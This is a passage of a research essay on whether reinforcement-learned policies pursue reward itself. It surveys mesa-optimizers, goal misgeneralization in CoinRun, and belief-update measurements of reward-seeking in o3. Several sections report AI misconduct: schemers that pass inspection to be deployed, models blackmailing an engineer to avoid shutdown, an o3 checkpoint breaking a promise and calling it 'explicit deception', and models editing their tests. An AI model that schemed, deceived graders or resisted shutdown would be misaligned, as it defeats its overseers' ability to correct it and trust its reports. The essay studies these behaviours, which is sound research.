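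The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activations, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square. Together, these predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network built the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a short route that would not work with a longer one. When the researchers altered the activations that encoded a plan, the player's moves changed accordingly.

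So model-free training can produce a policy that plans. The plans that Bush and colleagues read from the network were about boxes and squares, which fits Turner's argument, but they had looked only for such concepts. Solving the puzzle and earning the reward also coincide in Sokoban, so the result doesn't show which of the two the network plans for.

### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

A network that plans ranks its plans by some standard, which may differ from the one used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms for the two standards. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A training program is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. A person optimized the bottle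 cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the training program is called the *base optimizer* and the network a *mesa-optimizer*. "Mesa" comes from Greek, and the paper offers it as the opposite of "meta". The *base objective* is the measure training uses to compare networks, such as loss or reward. The *mesa-objective* is the measure the network uses to compare its own possible outputs. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, and after training the network's outputs no longer depend on the base objective.

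A third term, the *behavioral objective*, is the objective an observer would infer from watching the system. Everything has one, though a bottle cap's is only to behave like a bottle cap. The cart's behavioral objective is to reach the lamp, but it has no mesa-objective because its network multiplies and adds without comparing possible moves.

In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The two-input network can serve as the agent's scoring rule if *x*₁ is 1 for a door, *x*₂ is 1 for anything red, and the agent goes to the object with the highest output. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, an agent with weights of (1.5, −0.5) goes to the door. Training that starts at (−1, 1) ends at (−0.5, 1.5), which produces an agent that goes to the box. An agent with weights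 of (0.5, 0.5) has no preference. All three agents have zero loss, and none is malfunctioning when it meets the blue door.

Adding a few blue doors to the training data would be enough to separate these objectives. Other pairs are harder to separate. Suppose the reward depends on a lamp, and the only way to turn the lamp on is to press a button and wait ten seconds. An agent that wants the lamp on and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. An outside observer can tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp, but training compares only the agents' behaviour, which is the same.

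Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why training might favour a substitute objective over the base objective. An agent that cared only about the base objective would have to work out afresh how each of its actions affects that objective. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes more computation than disliking pain. They call their comparison with evolution an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny, and say that nobody understands well when training produces mesa-optimizers.

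The paper defines its terms by internal search, which makes them precise but may leave out systems that matter. It assumes that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, though it acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient. A policy built from thousands of habits might persistently pursue a goal without any internal search.

Van Merwijk thought the paper already contained Turner's main point, and wrote in the comments on Turner's essay that calling reward an objective was only a choice of words, since the paper's argument made sense only if reward affects a network by changing its computations. The two agree about this mechanism, but Turner replied that the word matters because people who call reward an objective then reason as though the policy had that objective. The paper also describes a case that Turner's argument does not rule out, in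 which a network with some other mesa-objective understands its training and temporarily pursues high reward so that training will leave it unchanged.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to bring these possibilities into a single framework. It describes an AI system in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that affect what it does. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the probabilities of the system's actions. During training, patterns gain influence when they lead to behaviour that training rewards. The model predicts which patterns will be influential once the system is in use from how strongly training rewards their behaviour and how likely they were to arise in the first place.

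In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions it "believes" will lead to some outcome X. This is close to the action-based theory of desire, but the essay uses "motivation" only to predict behaviour and does not claim that the network contains anything structured like a belief or a motive. The definition is also very broad, because any behaviour fits it if X is the action itself, much as the bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

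The essay's example is an AI system that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests the code passes plus a score from another model, and some of the tests are wrong. Three kinds of motivation can all earn the highest possible reward:

- Reward-seekers want the reward itself. They belong to a wider group, fitness-seekers, which want either influence over the deployed system's behaviour or something that leads directly to it.
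- Schemers want something that they can get only after training, such as power over a long period, and earn reward so that training preserves them.
- Mixtures of narrower drives, which the essay calls kludges, might combine a drive to pass tests with a drive to please the scoring model. Together they happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour.

A system that only wants to write the code its developers intended will do slightly worse, because it will fail the faulty tests. The table shows how all four systems behave in one such task and two later situations.

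| Motivation | Ten tests, one of them faulty | Developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful code | A chance, once in use, to gain lasting power unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Passes ten | Accepts | Probably acts as if training might still be going on |
| A long-term goal | Passes ten | Declines, to avoid revealing itself | Takes it if the risk is low enough |
| A mixture of narrow drives | Passes ten | Depends on the drives | Depends on the drives |
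| What the developers intended | Passes nine | Declines | Declines |

The reward depends only on the column for the ten tests, where the first three motivations are identical. They are like the points on the two-input network's line of zero loss, but the differences between them could have much larger consequences. The model therefore supports Turner's claim that selection for reward doesn't single out reward-seekers. It also supports Christiano's claim, because a flawed reward puts an agent that only wants to do the task at a disadvantage. Developers can reduce that disadvantage by correcting the tests, or by changing the instructions during training to ask for the behaviour that the tests reward.

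When several motivations are equally successful, the outcome depends on how likely each was to arise, and the essay's arguments about this point in different directions. There are many possible long-term goals and nearly all of them would lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely. But a schemer has to work out every time that reward serves its goal, a step a reward-seeker can skip. Habits suited to particular situations are faster still, but they give no guidance on an unfamiliar task, where an agent that knows what will score well has the advantage. Varied training should therefore favour general motivations over mixtures, though developers who use only a few kinds of reward may get a mixture anyway. Nobody has measured how strong any of these effects is, so the model lists candidates with reasons for and against each, without probabilities.

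Developers also select systems by inspecting them before release and retraining them if they dislike what they find. For example, they might offer a system a high reward for writing harmful code. A strict reward-seeker writes the code and fails the check. A competent schemer may pass because it wants to be deployed, so inspection can remove reward-seekers and leave schemers behind.

The model works best if training has had time to find the highest-scoring behaviour, and the essay says that training for current systems generally ends before then. Many finish reinforcement learning without ever having tried certain tricks that would have scored higher, and their behaviour stays close to what they learned from imitating text. The order in which a system tries strategies can also matter. If it tries a crude way of cheating on a test early in training and loses reward for it, it may never try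 a subtler version that would have succeeded. As with the second lever, a strategy that the policy never tries cannot gain influence, however much reward it would have received.

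## Experiments on what trained policies pursue

Policies with different goals can earn the same reward in training, so researchers can't identify a policy's goal from its reward alone. In the usual experiment, they train a policy in situations where two candidate goals require the same actions, then test it in a situation where the goals require different actions and see which goal its behavior fits. The policy has to stay competent in the test. If it only bumps into walls, researchers learn about its abilities but not its goal.

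### The CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal was the coin would have played the same way as one whose goal was to go right. In the test levels the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

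Counting coins is a misleading way to measure this behaviour, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by counting how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin.

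The agent's behavior could also be described as heading for the end wall, rather than going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

The network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward. The training program uses these estimates to calculate updates. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent pursuing the reward its critic predicted would have stopped there, but this one kept running, as it had when it passed the coin.

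The same paper describes a game in which the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having, but the test levels reversed that ratio. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

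More varied training fixes much of this. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to seek coins anywhere. But engineers can vary training this way only if they have thought of the rival goal and can build a training situation that penalizes it.

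### Preferences left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens when an agent trains on one goal and then on another, as language models do in successive stages of training. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had one kind of training. Brown and Young's agents moved through small mazes towards objects that combined a colour with a shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the current goal object and -0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on a second for 3 million more. The researchers later added 190 agents whose mazes sometimes contained a decoy object.

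The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one, if either, it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some of which included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal. They then scored every object for each agent using the Elo system for ranking chess players, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This result is surprisingly orderly, since training never required most of these agents to rank objects consistently.

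The rankings reflected the agents' full training history. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When two successive goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and developed little preference for the new one. For example, an agent that learned to seek another red shape before training on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

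Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal is worth a set amount. Suppose all values start at 0, the set amount is 2, and colour and shape values change equally fast. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross.

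| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond and red cross, in either order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After either of the first two training histories, the agent values both of its training goals at 2 or more. Yet the first agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, and the second would choose the cross. Order makes no difference in the bottom row because the goals have nothing in common. The real agents also showed no strong order effects in such cases.

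The full model lets some features change faster than others, because shapes influenced the agents more than colours did. It also lets training on one feature affect another. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear cases, compared with 87.10 per cent for a version that ignored the order of the stages and 77.28 per cent for one that considered only the last stage. So the earlier goal matters a good deal, but order explains only a small part of the variation overall. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point per agent, and agents in mazes are very different from chatbots. Still, the reward at the end of training clearly did not determine what their agents preferred.

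In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about the values their developers intended for them, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

### Good scores on one test by different routes

A test can have the same weakness as a training score. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude models and other developers' models sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. Its main measure was the average rate of misconduct in three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

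The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces similar dilemmas and declines to misbehave. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then regenerated the transcripts with added instructions that led the AI to discuss its values while declining, and removed those instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

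Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement by training on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, with nothing to gain and no action to take. This took 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the large set of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of misconduct. The researchers warn that training on cases like the test can hide a problem, because it improves the test score without much effect elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

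Kutasov and colleagues think the advice works because it teaches reasons along with actions. The experiments partly support this, but the advice was also edited more carefully. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate rose to 19 per cent. The quality of the text therefore matters a great deal, whatever it teaches. The comparison is also less controlled than the one in CoinRun because the models trained on different data. It does show that two models with nearly the same low rate of misconduct on a test can behave differently outside it.

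### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

None of these experiments tests whether a policy pursues reward itself, which is harder to do with the CoinRun design. Engineers can penalize a policy that heads for the wall by moving the coin elsewhere in training, but they cannot penalize a competent reward-seeker in the same way, because it will do whatever they reward.

A researcher could instead state in the prompt that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, rewards one thing while the user wants another. Capable models often recognize this as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so.

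Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

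The experiments change a model's beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training the model further on invented articles, memos, textbooks and other documents written as if some claim were true. One claim is that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, over the longer for-loop. The choice is a matter of style and has no right answer. The documents describe only what the grader prefers and never show an AI acting on it, so a model can't learn the behaviour by copying.

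In early trials the researchers gave each model a belief about only one party. The results were hard to interpret because a model that learns graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please the user. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law requires comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and started writing comprehensions.

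The final method therefore sets two parties against each other, in five steps:

1. Write documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions, and an equal amount in which users prefer loops.
2. Write a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each collection.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
5. Subtract the percentage of answers with comprehensions in the second copy from the percentage in the first.

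A model that ignores both parties might use comprehensions 60 per cent of the time in each copy, for a gap of zero. A model that always follows the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the user would have a gap of −100. Højmark and colleagues mostly express the gap in log-odds when comparing tasks, because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 can't move much closer to that limit.

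They repeated this with two other aspects of style, and with OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation in place of the users. Each model trained on about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership models, but the user model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Even so, the method is better at showing how a model has changed than at ranking the parties it favours.

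### Reward-seeking in o3 and in models that cheat

The researchers mainly studied o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They used four checkpoints, copies of the model's weights saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. This run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

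They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed it. Gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed little by comparison, if at all, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone. The increase in the grader's favour was large on short tasks and tasks involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

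Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to write a program using a tool that required a supervisor's permission. The supervisor gave permission only if the model promised never to use the tool.

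| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it had read any of the documents, so they don't explain why it did so. The documents changed its behaviour mainly when they led it to believe that the grader rewards honesty, and it then kept a promise that OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted it to break. On the early checkpoint, both collections lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to regulators or face bad consequences, showed the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint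 and a large one for the late checkpoint.

In a transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's supposed rule against lying. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, and that these would fail if the task was unfinished. It called what it was about to do "explicit deception", made the promise and used the tool.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had trained to cheat. The training rewarded any program that passed its tests, and both models had learned to edit the tests. On list comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheats, but only from 2 to 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Redwood's staff already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents did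 not mention editing tests, so a habit of editing them would not explain why these models also became more responsive to the grader's supposed preference about loops.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with further reinforcement learning because finding out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every task. A small extension of the earlier two-lever example shows how this could work.

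Suppose again that "do the task" earns 1, "do whatever scores best" earns 1.1, and the policy starts by choosing the second strategy 1 per cent of the time. Suppose also that after 200 attempts at a task, the policy has learned habits for it that earn 1.1 without reasoning about reward. From then on, the updates favour neither strategy. With a single task, the share of "do whatever scores best" has only risen to about 1.2 per cent by then.

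Suppose the policy now trains on ten tasks. Habits for one task are useless in the others, so each must be learned from the 200 attempts at its own task. But if "do whatever scores best" is a single tendency that applies to every task, all 2,000 attempts strengthen it, and its share reaches about 99 per cent before the habits develop. If the tendency must also be learned separately for each task, its share stays near 1.2 per cent in each.

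Varied training stopped the CoinRun agent from running past the coin, but it could thus encourage this other substitute goal. The calculation assumes that the tendency carries over completely and that the habits don't carry over at all. Real models will fall somewhere in between. The o3 results do not show where, because they come from one training run and the researchers did not vary the number of tasks.

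### How far to trust the measurement

The gap could increase for reasons other than reward-seeking. Later checkpoints might learn the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length. Højmark and colleagues tested these and several other explanations, and none accounted for the results. The gaps between the other parties stayed flat, which is also evidence against a general improvement in learning the documents. Each party had the same number of documents and nearly the same number of tokens. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final percentages differed by only 4 points. But the repetitions shared more than 80 per cent of their documents, so the true variation is probably larger.

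One remaining weakness is that the method measures a retrained copy of the model, and training on 20 million tokens of invented text may change more than one belief. The researchers did not compare the copies with the originals on a broad range of unrelated prompts. Models also failed to recall the documents on some tasks, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't recall the belief. The tasks were also mostly short, while reward-seeking would do the most harm in long projects with little supervision.

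These problems make it hard to say how much any one model seeks reward. They weaken the comparison between early and late checkpoints less, because both went through the same procedure with the same documents. I am more cautious about extending the result to other companies' models, since different training tasks could easily produce a different trend.

### Whether a model that follows its grader values reward

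Turner returned to the subject in December 2025 because people kept asking whether cheating by language models had refuted his 2022 essay. He thought they were confusing two behaviors that are both called "reward hacking". In the first, a model finds an unintended way to produce a high-scoring answer, such as writing the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. The second is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the score for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. According to Turner, nearly all the reward hacking observed by then was of the first kind. When an Anthropic experiment gave a model the chance to alter its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

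Turner did not think a model's written reasoning could settle the matter either. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about AI systems. It may also want the reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

The 2026 study answers part of this. It changes a model's belief about the grader and finds that behaviour changes too, which neither a fixed habit of cheating nor a loose use of words would explain. It does not count cheating as evidence of reward-seeking or rely on what models write about their motives. Imitation is harder to rule out, because a model might act as a reward-seeker after reading that AI systems are like that. But this would explain where the disposition came from without showing that the model lacks it, and reading alone does not explain why the gap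 grew during reinforcement learning.

In one half of the promise experiment, the late checkpoint came close to being what Turner called a reward optimizer, a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task done, it broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time, although it needed the forbidden tool to finish. A defender of Turner could reply that the model took honesty to be the real task. The experiment also covers few situations. Turner's 2025 prediction sets a stricter standard, under which the system must try to interfere with the reward signal itself, and these results do not show the late checkpoint doing that.

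*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post, gives a simpler example. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint of o3 answers 4. The model appears to pursue reward without completing the task, though the researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, and a model could also mistake the block of text for an instruction. Across the researchers' tests of this kind, the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

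Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake (terminal reward-seeking) from one that wants it as a means to something else (instrumental reward-seeking). A model that wants approval and a schemer protecting its weights would both have a large gap. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

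A variation on the method might distinguish these two motives. Researchers could give one copy of a model documents saying that the grader's scores determine how its weights will change, and give another copy documents saying that the scores are recorded but never used. A model that wants a high score for its own sake should behave the same in both cases, while one that follows the grader to protect its weights should stop following it in the second. The result would depend on whether the model fully believed the documents, and a model with a cautious long-term plan might keep following the grader in case the scores were used after all.

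Evidence from inside a network could help here. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found activations that represent the grader. When they altered the activations to weaken this representation during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This shows that the model was using information about the grader even when it did not mention the grader, but again it does not show what the information was used for.

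The late o3 checkpoint is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that seeks reward in at least some situations, because its behavior changed with its beliefs about the grader. The increase in its reward during training is not evidence of this, since training also raised the reward of the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin.

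## Tests that separate settling from pursuing a goal

The experiments on o3 tested for a goal by changing what the model believed. Marbles and training runs have no beliefs to change, so comparing them with a policy requires tests that work on any system, and philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have proposed several. We can try these tests on a marble in a bowl, a training run, the Hopfield network with four units and one stored pattern, and a policy that steers an agent through mazes to a lamp by the shortest open route.

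### Getting round an obstacle

In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a nearby magnet, and Romeo moves just as directly towards Juliet if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and never pass round its edge. If a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds another way. The filings follow a fixed path that may or may not reach the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path to it. James made this choice of means his criterion for the presence of a mind.

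Another of his comparisons shows which obstacles make a useful test. Air bubbles rising through water get stuck under an upside-down jar. A frog in the same place explores, then swims down, away from the air, so that it can come up outside the rim. A marble rolling downhill can get past a thin peg because the ground beside the peg also slopes down, but it can't get past a card so wide that every way around it begins with a climb.

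Training has the same limitation. In the cart network, the correct policy requires *w*₁ × *w*₃ to equal 0.5. If an engineer freezes *w*₃ at 0.2, training raises *w*₁ to 2.5 and reaches the same policy by another route, because that route leads downhill all the way. But a ridge stops training, as it would if the loss for a single weight were (*w*² − 1)²/4 + 0.1*w* + 0.2. A run that starts at *w* = 2 with small steps stops near 0.95, where the loss is about 0.30. The loss is only 0.10 near *w* = −1.05, but to get there the weight would have to cross a point where the loss is 0.46. Momentum or noise can carry weights over a low ridge, as a shake can bounce a marble over a card, but neither depends on what lies on the other side.

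A Hopfield network stuck in a mixture of stored patterns is in a similar position. To reach one of those patterns, it may first have to flip a unit in a way that raises the energy, which it never does.

The maze policy takes such detours. When someone closes a corridor, the agent turns round and walks away from the lamp to reach another corridor. The cart's network receives only the distance to the lamp, so if a block stood on the track and a siding led round it, the cart would keep pushing against the block.

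A system may pass the obstacle test without pursuing a goal, as James's own examples suggest. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If an experimenter cuts off that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord has intelligence, and James reported their reasoning without endorsing it. The frog might instead have two reflexes, with the second starting when the irritation continues. Similarly, a policy trained on thousands of closed corridors may have learned a habit for dealing with them. A better test would use a kind of obstacle that never occurred in training.

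### Nagel's independent variables

Nagel tried to exclude marbles and pendulums by adding a condition to plasticity and persistence. The variables governing a goal-directed system also had to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one at any moment was compatible with any value of the others. Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, and Bedau finds a counterexample to each possible reading.

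On the simplest reading, the condition requires at least two independent variables of any kind. This excludes an ideal pendulum, which is governed by gravity alone. But a pendulum would meet the condition if its bob hung from a rubber band whose length changed with the temperature, or if the whole pendulum hung from a balloon that drifted up and down, slightly changing the pull of gravity. Both would qualify because temperature and air pressure do not depend on gravity. Neither seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum, and most real pendulums have some complication of this kind.

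Nagel's defenders could answer that temperature and altitude do not help bring the bob back, whereas the kidneys and the muscles both help restore the blood's water level. The defenders could therefore require two independent restoring forces, which would exclude the rubber and balloon pendulums. Bedau replies with a steel bob that swings above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism both pull it back, and neither depends on the other, yet adding a magnet does not give the pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water level, not to each other.

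Another version requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. That excludes all the pendulums and nearly everything else, because a working goal-directed system matches its corrections to its disturbances. Nagel therefore made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the spread of its arms no longer has a fixed relation to the engine's speed. The relation comes from how someone built the machine, and no law of nature guarantees it. Bedau points out that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, since nothing brings the marble back if someone smashes the bowl.

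The last version requires the causal connection between disturbance and correction to be complicated and indirect. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that meets this requirement without pursuing a goal. It involves a balloon, a rubber band, a distant waterfall that powers an electromagnet, and a heater controlled by the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

These examples show that complexity alone does not create a goal. They are weaker evidence for Bedau's broader conclusion that no condition on a system's causal structure could work, because the additions do nothing to help the bob reach the bottom. A mechanism that detected a blocked path and lifted the bob over the obstruction would also add complexity, and would change the result of James's test. Bedau looks for the missing condition in value, while others have proposed a history of selection, an internal representation of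 the goal, or self-maintenance.

Nagel's condition is no better at separating settling from pursuit in neural networks. In the cart network, *w*₁ and *w*₃ can take any values independently, and each can correct an error when the other is frozen, much as the kidneys and muscles can both restore the water level. The Hopfield network's four units can start in any of their 16 combinations. So the training run and the Hopfield network both meet the two simplest versions of the condition, although neither will climb a ridge to reach a minimum on the other side.

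### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Another approach is to stop looking for a dividing line and measure the two signs. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, define persistence as

(*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves a system makes, *G* is the number that bring it nearer the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random in the same surroundings. A system that always moves nearer scores 1, and one that moves at random scores about 0. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and fit a straight line. If the slope of the line is *S*, plasticity is 1/*S*. A system that goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1, while a wandering path gives a steeper slope and a lower score.

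Lee and McShea applied the measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel towards a chemical that attracts them. In most parts of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, which means about 52 in every 100 moves went towards the chemical. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 runs, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid squares, and plasticity was about 0.18.

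Lee and McShea do not conclude that people are more persistent and less plastic than bacteria, because the two set-ups were too different to compare. The scores varied continuously, which suggests to them that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A system can also score high on one measure and low on the other, which suggests that goal-directedness has several dimensions, as intelligence may. For example, someone who works at a task constantly but in tiny zigzags has high persistence and low plasticity, while someone who mostly drifts but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity. Lee and McShea set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed, and say that the measures alone cannot settle whether it is.

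Applying the measures to training shows why they cannot. In the one-weight run with a loss of (*w* − 3)²/2 and a step size of 0.5, every step moves the weight closer to 3, and the path is exactly as long as the starting distance from 3. Persistence and plasticity are both 1, higher than the bacterium's or the person's scores. With a step size of 1.5, the weight jumps past 3 each time but lands half as far away as before. Persistence is still 1, but the path is three times the starting distance, so plasticity is 0.33.

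A marble's scores depend almost entirely on friction. Suppose each swing carries it 90 per cent as far up the side as the last. It then spends nearly as much time moving away from the bottom as towards it, so its persistence is about 0.02. It travels 19 times its starting distance before it stops, which gives a plasticity of 0.05. In thick syrup, the same marble creeps straight to the bottom and scores 1 on both measures, though the syrup hasn't given it a goal.

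The maze policy can score lower on persistence than the marble in syrup because it takes detours. Suppose the lamp is six squares to the east behind a wall, and the agent has to go three squares north, six east and three south. Nine of its 12 moves bring it nearer the lamp in a straight line. If a random move has an even chance of doing so, persistence is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.5. If we measure distance along the open corridors instead, all 12 moves bring it nearer and persistence is 1. But whoever measures distance that way has already taken the wall into account, and James's test was meant to detect whether the agent can do that.

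The measures are useful for comparing systems that we already agree have goals, such as two species of migrating bird. They don't help us decide whether a system has a goal, because the simplest system often takes the most direct path.

### Redirecting a system with a small change

The AI researcher Alex Flint also treats the difference between a ball and an agent as a matter of degree. His essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. A ball in a valley is such a system. Billiard balls are not, because moving one mid-game changes where they all come to rest. Neither is a satellite, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

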